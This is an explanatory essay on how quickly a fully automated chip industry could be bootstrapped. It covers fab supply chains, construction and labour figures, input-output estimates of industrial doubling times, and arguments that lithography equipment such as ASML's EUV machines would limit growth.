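# Bootstrapping robots, machine tools and fabs for fully automated chip manufacturing

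## What a chip factory is made of, and where people still do the work

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The most advanced fabs make the chips that train and run AI systems, and some researchers expect those systems to eventually run industry, including chipmaking. A chip industry without human workers would need robots to construct its buildings and maintain its machines. At first, factories operated by people would make those robots and nearly everything else the industry used. In bootstrapping, the existing industry builds the first parts of the automated one, which then builds the rest. How long that takes depends on what a fab consists of, what its suppliers need, and which jobs along the way people still have to do by hand.

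### The chain behind a fab

In *The chip landscape*, the OECD describes wafer fabrication as depositing, patterning and etching materials until they form a circuit on the wafer. One machine lays down a thin film, another prints a pattern on it with light, a third removes the material the pattern leaves exposed, and the wafer repeats the cycle. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that a leading-edge chip has up to 110 patterned layers, compared with about 40 for a chip of the much older 65-nanometre generation. Each kind of step has its own chip tool, a machine in the fab that performs or checks only that kind of step.

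Herbert Blaschitz outlined a large new fab in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. He is an executive at Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. The fab's cleanroom, a hall with tightly filtered air, covers 40,000 square metres and holds 2,000 chip tools. Each tool has about 50 connections to power, gases, water and exhaust, so the fab has about 100,000 in all. The plant costs more than $20 billion. The building accounts for $4–6 billion of that, and the tools for most of the rest.

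The toolmakers in turn buy much of what goes into their machines. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, had 5,100 suppliers and sold 535 systems in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. When chip tools ran short in the early 2020s, the missing parts were often ordinary ones. Neowin's *After chip shortage, manufacturers are now facing shortage of chip making equipment* lists valves, pumps, special cables, sensors and engineering plastics alongside precision lenses. Many such parts are shaped by machine tools, such as lathes and grinders, which cut or form parts for other machines, including other machine tools.

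Traced backwards from the finished chip, the chain has six links:

1. The fab itself: the building, the cleanroom, and the supply of power, water and air.
2. Chip tools.
3. The components of chip tools, such as lenses, pumps, valves, power supplies and chips.
4. The machine tools that make those components.
5. Purified materials: blank wafers, gases and chemicals, and the raw materials behind them, such as tungsten and germanium.
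6. Robots, if no people are to do the physical work at links 1 to 5.

The sixth link turns the chain into a loop. Robots need chips for their processors, sensors and motor controllers, chips are made in fabs, and a fab with no human workers needs robots to build and maintain it.

A smaller loop of the same kind already exists, because chipmaking tools contain chips. One process tool takes about 100 field-programmable gate arrays (chips that the buyer configures after manufacture), according to *Chipping in for Equipment Suppliers*, an article by two executives of SEMI, the industry's trade association. The average wait for fab equipment rose from 3–6 months in 2020 to 14 months in July 2021, partly because such chips were scarce. "They need chips to make more chips," SEMI's president, Ajit Manocha, said of the toolmakers in 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip shortage*.

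SEMI estimated that the toolmakers' needs in this loop amount to far less than 1% of the world chip market, and that a typical process tool accounts for at least 2 million chips of output a year. SEMI was asking for its members to get priority for scarce chips, so its estimates deserve some caution. But even if they were a hundred times too generous, a tool would still account for many times more chips in a year than it contains. The danger in 2021 was that other buyers would get the chips first. Robots might take a larger share of the chip supply, because far more of them would be needed.

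### What machines do and what people do

People rarely touch the wafers in a modern fab. At the Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, around 700 sealed pods carry wafers along overhead tracks from one tool to the next, according to *Inside Fab 21* (Evertiq, 2026), which describes a video of the plant. *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* (Hirabara, 2026) reports that full automation of this kind arrived with the fabs built for 300-millimetre wafers. Once a pod docks, the tool loads the wafer and processes it without an operator.

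Almost everything around that flow of wafers is still manual. McKinsey calls fab construction extremely labour-intensive, from site preparation to "hookup", which means connecting each tool to its utilities. Pipefitters, electricians and welders do the hookup under engineers who plan it. TSMC, for example, has advertised for a *Hookup Construction Engineer II* to lead a technical team through the planning and execution of hookup. Technicians at the toolmakers do much of the tools' assembly by hand, and the toolmakers' engineers travel with the tools to install and adjust them.

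Technicians then maintain the tools by opening and cleaning them and replacing seals and worn parts. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, told a trade-show audience that robots still struggled with the fine movements this takes, such as fitting an O-ring or driving a screw. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, which reported the talk, is at least a year old, and robot hands have been changing quickly. But the industry is plainly still at an early stage in automating maintenance, since it was only in April 2026 that Hirabara announced a new group to standardise how maintenance robots communicate.

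A fab needs a lot of human work even when its cleanroom is nearly empty. According to McKinsey, direct labour makes up about 30% of a US fab's running costs and maintenance another 20%, and wages are a large part of maintenance costs too. Some of this work isn't manual. Samsung's vacancies at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, which The Investor reviewed in spring 2026, include process engineers and capacity planners as well as cleanroom technicians. Software could presumably take over much of the engineers' and planners' work before any robot could replace the technicians.

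### How many people it takes

Blaschitz estimates that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 15,000 to 20,000 person-years. Over the 24 months that construction takes in the United States, that is an average of 7,500 to 10,000 people on site, with more at the peak.

Figures from actual sites are similar. Samsung estimates that construction at Taylor supported 8,868 direct jobs in 2024, though "supported" is a term from economic-impact studies and may not match the number of workers on site. At TSMC's site in Phoenix, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) put the number of construction workers on the new south campus at 12,000 to 15,000 in November 2026. That figure comes from the White House, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*, and it covers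 several buildings. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told Reuters that the number of available construction workers was a physical limit on the Arizona expansion, as Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США* reported in July 2026.

Installing the tools takes fewer people, with rarer skills. Industry sources told The Investor that ASML, Lam Research, KLA and other equipment companies would send at least 1,500 engineers to Taylor to install and qualify their machines, alongside about 1,500 Samsung staff.

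Samsung also expects to have about 1,500 permanent employees at Taylor by the end of 2026, according to Taylor Press' *Samsung says it's on track for 2026 opening* (2026), and 1,800 within a decade. TSMC's Arizona plant is larger. The company's video puts its workforce at around 3,000, and City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* gives more than 3,500 for the whole operation, which had one fab in production and a second still waiting to start. TrendForce reported an expected 12,000 direct jobs for six Arizona fabs and their related facilities, or at most 2,000 per fab. These figures are all consistent with 1,500 to 3,000 people per leading-edge fab.

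On these numbers, building a fab takes about as much labour as running it for 5 to 13 years, not counting work by toolmakers and their suppliers. An industry that doubled its number of fabs every year would need 5 to 13 builders for every operator, so robots that could only run existing fabs would leave most of the work undone.

### How long a fab takes to build

The figures for how long a fab takes to build cover different periods. Exyte's regional comparison starts with permits and design. According to Semiconductor Digest, it ends when wafer production can start, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* ends the Taiwanese figure at handover to the owner, which may come earlier. McKinsey counts from the start of construction to volume production. An older study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at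 Georgetown University, covered 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020 and counted from groundbreaking to production. TrendForce gives its averages in days, which the table converts to months.

| Region | Exyte: permits and design to first wafers or handover | McKinsey: construction start to volume production | CSET: groundbreaking to production, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 19 months | 28–32 months (East Asia) | 21 months |
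| Japan | – | 28–32 months (East Asia) | 19 months |
| South Korea | – | 28–32 months (East Asia) | 20 months |
| Southeast Asia | 23 months (Singapore and Malaysia) | – | 26 months |
| Europe | 34 months | 40–50 months | – |
| United States | 38 months | over 50 months for some fabs | 24 months |

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites quicker permits and round-the-clock construction crews as reasons for Taiwan's lead. Blaschitz stressed experience. He said a Taiwanese construction drawing leaves out half of what a Western one shows, because the crews do this work every day and don't need the detail. That knowledge is in people's heads, and a robot crew would have to acquire it somehow.

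Newer evidence from Arizona is mixed. TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first fab there from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. The company now wants to cut construction to two years, according to New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*. It broke ground on the third fab in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expects the first tools to be moved in in September 2027. That would be 29 months after groundbreaking, so TSMC has yet to build an Arizona fab in two years.

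### Delay, growth and the two questions

A lead time is the time from ordering a machine, plant or material to having it in use. By August 2026, the lead time for ordinary etching and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months, and the imported radio-frequency power supplies that go into such tools took up to 24 months, according to Chinese press reports that TrendForce collected in *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026).

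A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. For machines, it must specify which quantity, because the stock (all the machines in use) and the flow (the new ones added each year) can double at very different speeds. Suppose a city has 1,000 buses, buys 100 more in the first year, doubles its purchases every year after that and scraps none. Over four years it buys 100, 200, 400 and 800 buses, and its fleet grows to 1,100, 1,300, 1,700 and 2,500. Purchases double by the second year, but the fleet doesn't double until the fourth. If purchases kept doubling, the fleet would eventually grow almost as fast as they do. ASML's 535 systems are a flow, so doubling that number would fall far short of doubling the world's stock of lithography machines.

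Closure is the share of its parts and materials that a production system can make itself. A farm that grows its own seed and animal feed but buys its salt and tractor has high closure but is not self-sufficient. It could run for years without a new tractor, but it could not equip a second farm. Human-operated capacity means factories, suppliers and building crews where people do the physical work, even if AI plans it. A restaurant is human-operated if cooks prepare the food, even if software writes the menu and orders the ingredients.

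The subject comes down to two questions. The first is how much delay the chain adds between the point when AI systems can plan and direct the work and the point when an automated chip industry is producing on a large scale. The answer depends heavily on how much the links can overlap. As a crude example, a builder who waited 24 months for power supplies, then 12 for tools, and only then began a 38-month American fab project would need more than six years. Starting everything on the same day might reduce that to little more than 38 months.

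The other question is when growth will stop depending on human labour. That happens once the autonomous sector, the part of industry in which robots do all the physical work, could keep expanding even if people stopped supplying it. This requires very high closure, or large stockpiles of whatever the sector cannot make. If people working under AI direction can expand today's factories quickly, chip output could soar with little delay, many years before growth stops depending on human labour.

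## The view that automated industry doubles in about a year and chips do not stop it

Some researchers think an industry without human workers could double its output about once a year, even with machines no better than today's. If they are right, the supply chain behind a fab might delay an automated chip industry at the start but would do little to slow it afterwards. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimated how fast automated industry could grow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed calculation in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

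Both works are mainly about how fast factories, machines and robots could build more of themselves, with chips as one input among many.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time is the time it takes to double the world's stock of robots and other machines that do physical work. The stock of robots alone most recently took six years to double. For their estimates, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology, plus cheap and abundant AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

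The first estimate compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce each year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new plant and machinery a year can produce the equivalent of a second factory in a year. If it makes half as much, it needs two years. In 2022, US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and a value added (sales minus the materials and services it bought) of $2.6 trillion. Dividing capital by value added gives a doubling time of about two years.

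Forethought published both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, because a single large fab costs more than $20 billion and Binder, using Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) data, counts about $27 trillion of privately owned plant and equipment in the United States. The mistake doesn't affect the answer, which depends only on the ratio. The note's summary table also inverts both formulas, but the calculations use them the right way up. If every new machine went into use as soon as it was finished, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 17 months, before allowing for wear.

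Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they treat this as a small factor because builders in a hurry have finished very ambitious ones in under a year. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would cost something too, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh that. They also think very capable AI managers might cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, which accounts for most of the reduction to their final estimate of a year or less.

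Their other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce. At $100,000, a robot would earn back its cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The $100,000 cost of a robot includes only a small yearly share of the cost of the robot factory, as if the maker were renting it. If a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years has to do so in one, that share becomes ten times as large. Over two years it becomes only five times as large, and by then the robot has done $480,000 worth of work, which roughly covers the total cost. Building faster also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require builders to finish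 in weeks a factory that now takes one to two years. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour brings it back down to about a year or less, because the pay of engineers and managers might be half the cost of making a robot. Davidson and Hadshar trust this last estimate less than the first.

Both estimates rely on guessed factors of two or more to reach a doubling time of one year. The first also treats manufacturing as a single block, even though a plant that makes breakfast cereal can't make a second plant, and the plants that can make machinery depend on mines, power stations and builders outside manufacturing.

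### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, breaks the block up into hundreds of industries using an input-output table. The table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year, for example how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

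For his main calculation, Binder uses the BEA's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and data on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. From these he finds the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces beyond its current inputs.

The calculation rests on a balance for every product. Whatever the economy makes in a year either goes into making other things, replaces equipment that has worn out, or adds to the stock of equipment. In symbols:

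**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. A contains the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, B contains the buildings and machines it must own per dollar of yearly output, and D contains the part of those buildings and machines that wears out each year. Households get nothing, and there is no foreign trade. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies the equation. Every industry then grows at the same rate, so output and the stock of buildings and machines both double every 0.69/g years.

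An economy with only two industries is small enough to work out by hand. The numbers are invented.

| | Machine industry | Materials industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up per $1 of output | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machines needed per $1 of yearly output | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Share of machines that wear out each year | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year and uses up $40 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 to deliver $40. The machine industry needs $50 of machines and the materials industry needs $75, for a total of $125. A tenth of these, or $12.50, wear out during the year, which leaves $87.50 of the $100 of new machines for growth. Dividing $87.50 by $125 gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year, so the economy doubles in about 12 months.

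The mix of industries strongly affects growth. If the materials industry made $100 a year instead of $50, it would need $150 of machines, and the whole economy would need $200. After $20 of wear, only $80 of new machines would be left for growth. The growth rate would fall to 0.40, the doubling time would rise to 21 months, and $40 of materials would pile up unused every year. Cutting materials output below $50 wouldn't help, because the machine industry would run short of materials.

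### What the US tables give

Binder first treats labour as free and then adds the cost of replacing it. He assumes that a $30,000 robot works almost around the clock, doing the work of about four people who each cost $70,000 a year. A $425,000 data-centre server, including its share of the building and power supply, replaces the thinking of about 130 people. Replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work therefore takes about 10 cents' worth of robots and 5 cents' worth of data centre. These one-off purchases last for years, so they hardly slow growth. The tenfold case multiplies both the price of robots and the amount of computing by ten.

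| How intensively the economy runs its plant | Free labour | With robots and computing | With both at tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the year, with no downtime | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

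*Growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.*

The tenfold case's robot price of $300,000 is close to the present cost, so it isn't especially pessimistic. Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because makers produce few of them and do much custom engineering. He expects mass production to lower the price as it did for cars, which use similar parts. His computing figure is more uncertain, because it comes from an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. The plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude, and a factor of ten covers only part of it.

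In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in the US today. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. Most of the effort goes into buildings, metal and machines, while robot manufacturing takes up 1.4% of output and the data centres that run the robots' AI take up 0.5%.

The results are similar for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, including the United States, using coarser tables. He considers the data for Ireland and the United Kingdom unreliable. Without those two, the doubling times range from 12 months in France to 21 months in Germany, and the average growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 15 months. The 18 countries don't include Taiwan or South Korea, two of the most important chipmaking economies.

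### What delays do to the rate

So far we have assumed that every machine starts work the moment it is finished. In reality, materials sit in half-built factories for months or years. In a fast-growing economy this delay loses a lot of production, because the same materials in a working factory could have been producing more machines.

The two-industry example shows how much a delay between making a machine and putting it to work slows growth. If the delay is L years, the economy is e^(gL) times as large when the machine starts work as when it was made. The delay therefore has the same effect as needing e^(gL) times as much equipment. Without a delay, the balance in the example was 1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.25. With one, it becomes 1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.25 × e^(gL). A delay of six months lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.52 and lengthens the doubling time from 12 to 16 months. A delay of two years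 lowers the rate to 0.32 and lengthens the doubling time to 26 months. The two-year delay adds only 14 months to the doubling time because slower growth makes e^(gL) smaller for a given delay.

Binder makes the same correction for the US economy, with one delay for buildings and another for everything else. His growth rate with round-the-clock use is 0.79 a year before the delays. A six-month delay for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lower it to 0.66, which is a doubling time of 13 months. Two years for buildings and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46, or 18 months.

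These delays are averages over all the materials in a project. Builders use materials gradually, so Binder takes the average delay to be half the construction time. A two-year delay therefore corresponds to a building that takes four years, about as long as the slowest US fabs in McKinsey's comparison. Even if every building took that long, the economy would still double in a year and a half. Binder expects robot crews to finish factories in three to six months. He points to Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which was built in 168 days, though a car factory does not need a cleanroom like a fab's.

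Binder later gave each industry its own delay, which produced a growth rate of 0.68 per year and a doubling time of about a year. He allowed 90 days for a wafer to pass through an advanced fab, added time after construction for a new fab to reach normal production, and assumed that AI would cut both periods to about a third. He counted only the time it takes to make and install things, not the time customers spend in a queue. Leaving out queues matters for chip tools, whose lead times were 12 months or more in August 2026. A steadily growing economy would have enough toolmakers to clear such a queue, but an expansion starting from today's economy would face it immediately.

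Corrections for energy and consumption have effects of similar size. Poorer ores barely matter, since mining is a small part of the economy, but cheap oil would run out after about a fourfold expansion. An economy running on solar power and batteries at the costs projected for 2030 would grow at 0.45 a year and double in about 18 months. People would also want to consume some of the output. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder, who thinks competition between countries and companies would push the reinvested share higher.

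### Why chips would not be the limit

The estimated doubling time varies by section from about one year to two. Readers of the series asked whether chips would hold back the rest of industry, since a fab is among the most complex things anyone builds. Binder, posting as djbinder, doubted it because chipmaking needs only a small fraction of the economy's physical capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about its cost, and because an economy can make up for long lead times by building more chipmaking capacity.

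The two-industry example shows how the two reasons work together. Suppose chip plants make up 2% of the capital, or $2.50 of the $125, and start work three years after the economy pays for them, while everything else starts immediately. The growth rate then falls only from 0.70 to 0.62, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to a little over 13. The economy has to order enough chip plants for the size it will be in three years, when it will be more than six times as large, but these orders are still fairly small because chip plants are such a small share of the capital.

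This works once the economy has been growing for a while, because its earlier orders already allowed for the growth. At the start, nobody has placed those orders, so plants with a three-year lead time would add nothing for three years, however much money was available. The von Neumann rate therefore helps in estimating how fast an automated chip industry would grow, but is of little use in estimating how long the first new capacity would take.

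Binder later used another method to find industries that limit the growth of the rest. For each industry, he calculated how much of its own output is needed, directly and indirectly, to expand it. Doubling US machine-tool capacity would take 29 days' worth of machine-tool output, and doubling computing capacity would take 10 days' worth of computing. For electricity, the figure is 30 days with today's power stations but 1.6 years with solar panels. On this measure, electricity would limit a solar-powered economy long before machine tools or computing did.

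Binder gives no such figure for semiconductors, but he does compare the electricity that went into building an industry's plant with the electricity that goes into its yearly supplies. For semiconductors, 235 days of supplies take as much electricity as building the plant did, compared with 38 days for aluminium smelting. Chipmaking is therefore capital-intensive, though much less so than trucking, at 732 days. Binder also acknowledges that chips and robots need longer supply chains than energy does and might limit growth more.

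djbinder wrote that he was sceptical of a semiconductor bottleneck but hadn't investigated it in detail, and might be missing one hidden inside a larger sector. He also accepted that growth could suffer badly if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed, though he expected falling costs to solve that problem fairly soon.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption in the calculation is mature automation, meaning that robots can already do every physical job and industry already has the mix of factories that grows fastest. Binder argues that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate robots, since surgeons and underwater crews already do skilled work through remote-controlled machines. He thinks a few exceptions wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers,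 because workers freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. That assumes they could learn it in time. An electrician could perhaps learn fab hookup quickly, but learning to install and adjust a lithography machine takes much longer.

Today's economy is also far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest, with too many shops and offices and too few machine builders. In Binder's separate model of the transition, growth is slower at first, and physical production as a whole takes several years to double. A person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair for an estimate of a maximum growth rate.

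Binder also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which probably makes his estimated doubling time too long, because companies chose those methods when human labour was expensive. When he let the economy drop its offices, build cheaper equipment with a shorter life and return to older methods that need more labour and fewer machines, the doubling time fell to four to eight months. Davidson and Hadshar add learning by doing. Forethought expects, based on past cost declines in other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

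The assumption that matters most for chips is that dollar averages describe each industry well enough. More detailed tables have so far given faster growth. With free labour, Binder gets a US growth rate of 0.54 from a table of 45 sectors, 0.57 from the 71-sector table in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and 0.61 from 398 sectors. But even the most detailed table is coarse for chips. The BEA reports capital for only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each detailed sector the average for its group. Semiconductors get the average for all computers and electronics, although a dollar of output surely takes far more equipment in a fab than in a plant that assembles computers. The model also leaves out foreign trade, so it treats a Dutch lithography machine as if it were made in the United States by the average American method for that kind of product.

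This coarseness causes little error when a machine is scarce because it takes a lot of equipment to make, but a large error when its maker cannot expand quickly. Suppose that 1% of the output in the two-industry example consists of a special machine that takes twenty times as much equipment to make as the others. The growth rate drops from 0.70 to 0.64, and the economy still doubles in 13 months. Suppose instead that the special machine is no more expensive than any other, but every factory needs it and its only maker cannot expand by more than 20% a year, however much anyone pays. Once the economy had used up any slack, its growth rate would fall to about 0.2 and its doubling time would rise to between three and four years. The calculation would still give 0.70, because the dollar figures would be the same.

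## The view that chipmaking equipment holds growth down even with capable robots

The finest layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a very short wavelength, and only ASML sells EUV machines. If ASML and a few other toolmakers can't expand quickly, leading-edge chip output will grow slowly, even if the rest of industry has money and robot labour to spare.

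John Coleman, who develops AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States, argues for this view in detail in *John Coleman's Shortform*. He posted it on the forum LessWrong between late September 2025 and mid-February 2026. He asks what would happen if AI could suddenly do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. SEMI expects leading-edge capacity to grow by 14% a year without such AI. Coleman thinks such AI would raise that rate only to 16.8–18.2% over the next two to three years, even if working humanoid robots arrived at the same time. For the chip industry as a whole, he thinks growth would rise from 7% to 8.4–9.1%.

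At 14% a year, leading-edge capacity doubles in 5.3 years. At Coleman's higher rates it doubles in 4.1 to 4.5 years, while Binder's automated economy doubles in about a year.

### Why faster thinking would add little

Coleman expects AI to design fabs, schedule their construction, train their technicians and trace the causes of defects, and he thinks some engineering work might go 100 to 1,000 times faster. White-collar work would then no longer be a bottleneck, but the physical work would remain.

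Making EUV machines is the scarcest part of that work. Each one costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation in the fab, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. Coleman puts ASML's output at about 65 machines a year, though he also mistakenly gives 65 as a quarterly figure. AI could improve ASML's designs and planning, but its specialised suppliers would still need time to grind more optics and build more components, and ASML would still have to test and calibrate every machine.

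A fab can't make up for a missing EUV machine by buying more of other equipment, such as etching and deposition tools, because those tools can't print its finest layers. Leading-edge capacity therefore grows only about as fast as the supply of the scarcest tool, unless fabs find ways to use that tool less.

Once a fab has its tools, its engineers have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Improving yield is Coleman's field. A wafer goes through thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so a changed setting in step 50 might cause a defect in step 350. Some defects appear only when the fab is running 1,000 wafers a day, and sensors miss others. Engineers therefore process real wafers, study the failures, adjust the settings and try again. One pass through the fab can take months, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of this trial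 and error.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fab needs six rounds, each with three months of processing and one month of analysis, for a total of 24 months. If AI made the analysis instant, the total would fall to 18 months. To save much more time, AI would have to learn enough from each round to need fewer of them. Four rounds with instant analysis would take 12 months. Coleman accepts that AI could learn more from each round, but thinks it extremely unlikely that simulation could replace the rounds entirely.

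Other steps also take a fixed time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults appear. Nobody can install the tools until the building is up. Coleman estimates that construction takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and expects AI planning to save three to six months.

### Why robots would add little

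Coleman expects so little from humanoids mainly because leading-edge fabs already run without people, except for maintenance and repair. He likens a fab to a giant automatic waffle oven that one person fixes every few months, as opposed to a hundred people making waffles by hand. Replacing that one person with a robot would hardly increase the number of waffles.

Coleman also expects fabs to test humanoids for at least several months before trusting them, because a technician who puts the wrong seal into a machine can cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%, by reducing scrap and improving yield. He doesn't consider the supply of technicians a serious constraint, despite forecasts of large shortages. Entry-level training can take 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification two years. He thinks money and AI-designed courses could produce technicians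 faster than industry could produce millions of robots.

This argument is convincing for existing fabs but much weaker for new ones, because building each one takes thousands of construction workers. Coleman's own list of constraints includes constructing fabs, grinding optics and assembling lithography machines, and people do much of that work. Even if robots added almost nothing inside a finished fab, they could still help a great deal at ASML's suppliers.

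How much capable robots would matter depends on whether toolmakers are short of skilled people or of something else. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also expect limits on chip output over the next decade, but attribute them to shortages of skilled people. They think expanding production alone is unlikely to provide enough AI chips for more than 10³⁶ arithmetic operations in total by 2034, though they consider a significant expansion plausible. If they are right about the cause, AI and robots with the missing skills would remove much of the limit. Their result is therefore evidence that growth will be slow while people still do the work, and possibly evidence against Coleman's view that robots would change little.

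The cost of labour doesn't settle the matter. In another online discussion, one participant doubted that labour was a key bottleneck in chipmaking because it makes up only 20–30% of the cost of a modern fab. Another replied that this inference fails in a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

**Y = L^α × K^(1−α)**

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, and α is labour's share of costs. That share is the same whether labour is scarce or plentiful, so it can't be used to tell which is true. With α at 0.25, ten times as much labour would raise output by 78% with no new machines. A working fab would gain far less, because in the formula extra workers can replace missing machines, but no number of technicians can do the work of an EUV machine. The formula may be more realistic for building sites or assembly halls, where extra crews could work through the night.

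### How sure Coleman is, and what would change his mind

Coleman is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, which draws on more than three years of building AI for fabs. He is much less confident about what the AI could do and how it would affect chip output. He calls the 20–30% increase in the growth rate "ultimately a guess" based on his experience and reading. He also expects some of his timelines to be wrong because companies keep the relevant data secret. He used the language model Claude heavily for research and writing, but wrote most of the passages on robots and growth constraints himself.

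He names five developments that would change his mind:

- simulations that predict yield accurately without real wafers
- an increase in ASML's output from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a new way of printing chips that avoids EUV and that industry can scale up quickly
- past cases in which automation removed the need for trial and error in a complex physical process

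The ASML test is the most useful because anyone can check it against delivery figures. It is also very strict, since going from 65 to 200 machines in two years takes growth of 75% a year. If ASML took four years instead, its output would still grow by 32% a year, enough to make Coleman's forecast badly wrong in the long run.

### How far the 18% figure can be trusted

The range of 16.8% to 18.2% is 14% multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3. Coleman doesn't derive the 20–30% increase from a model, but his other numbers make it plausible for a short period. After three years, the higher growth rates would give 8–11% more leading-edge capacity than growth at 14%. Finishing every fab three to six months early would give 3–7% more capacity. Better yields could make up the rest, since raising a fab's yield from 70% to 75% would produce 7% more working chips from the same wafers.

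Both gains happen only once. If every fab opens six months early, capacity runs six months ahead of the old trend and then grows at the old rate, and yield can't exceed 100%. The growth rate would therefore fall back towards 14% after a few years, unless AI also helped the industry start more fabs and build more tools each year. So Coleman's range is probably too high for the long run if toolmakers can't expand faster than they already plan to, and possibly far too low if they can.

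Coleman asks about the next decade but gives numbers only for the first two to three years. New fabs take about that long to build, so most of the capacity that opens in that period comes from decisions companies have already made. Binder's calculation also allows for a slow start. A correct forecast for year three would therefore be weak evidence about year six.

Fixed durations are also a poor explanation for slow growth over a longer period. A nine-month assembly time determines when the first additional machine arrives, but ASML could assemble ten or a hundred machines at once if it had the halls, crews and parts. The two-industry example from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the effect of delay. If every machine in that economy took four years to go into use, the growth rate would fall from 0.70 to about 0.23, and the economy would still double in three years. The delay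 would have to exceed nine years for the doubling time to reach 5.3 years, the current figure for leading-edge capacity. Chipmaking would grow more slowly than the industries in the example because it needs more equipment per dollar of output, but delays from concrete and test runs can't account for most of the gap between the example's growth and today's.

To show that growth would stay below 20% for a decade, Coleman therefore needs a stronger claim, that toolmakers can't raise their yearly output much however many orders they receive. He mostly assumes this disputed point. But Bits&Chips' *TSMC waits, Intel pays for high-NA EUV* reported that ASML was delivering over 25% more systems than the year before and had told suppliers it would need more parts than it had forecast. The 25% figure covers older kinds of lithography as well as EUV, and one year of growth doesn't prove that ASML could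 sustain that rate.

*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, forecasts slower growth for EUV. Output would rise from about 70 machines a year to about 100 by 2030, when the total stock would reach about 700. Adding 100 machines to a stock of 600 would increase it by 16.7%, just below the lower end of Coleman's range.

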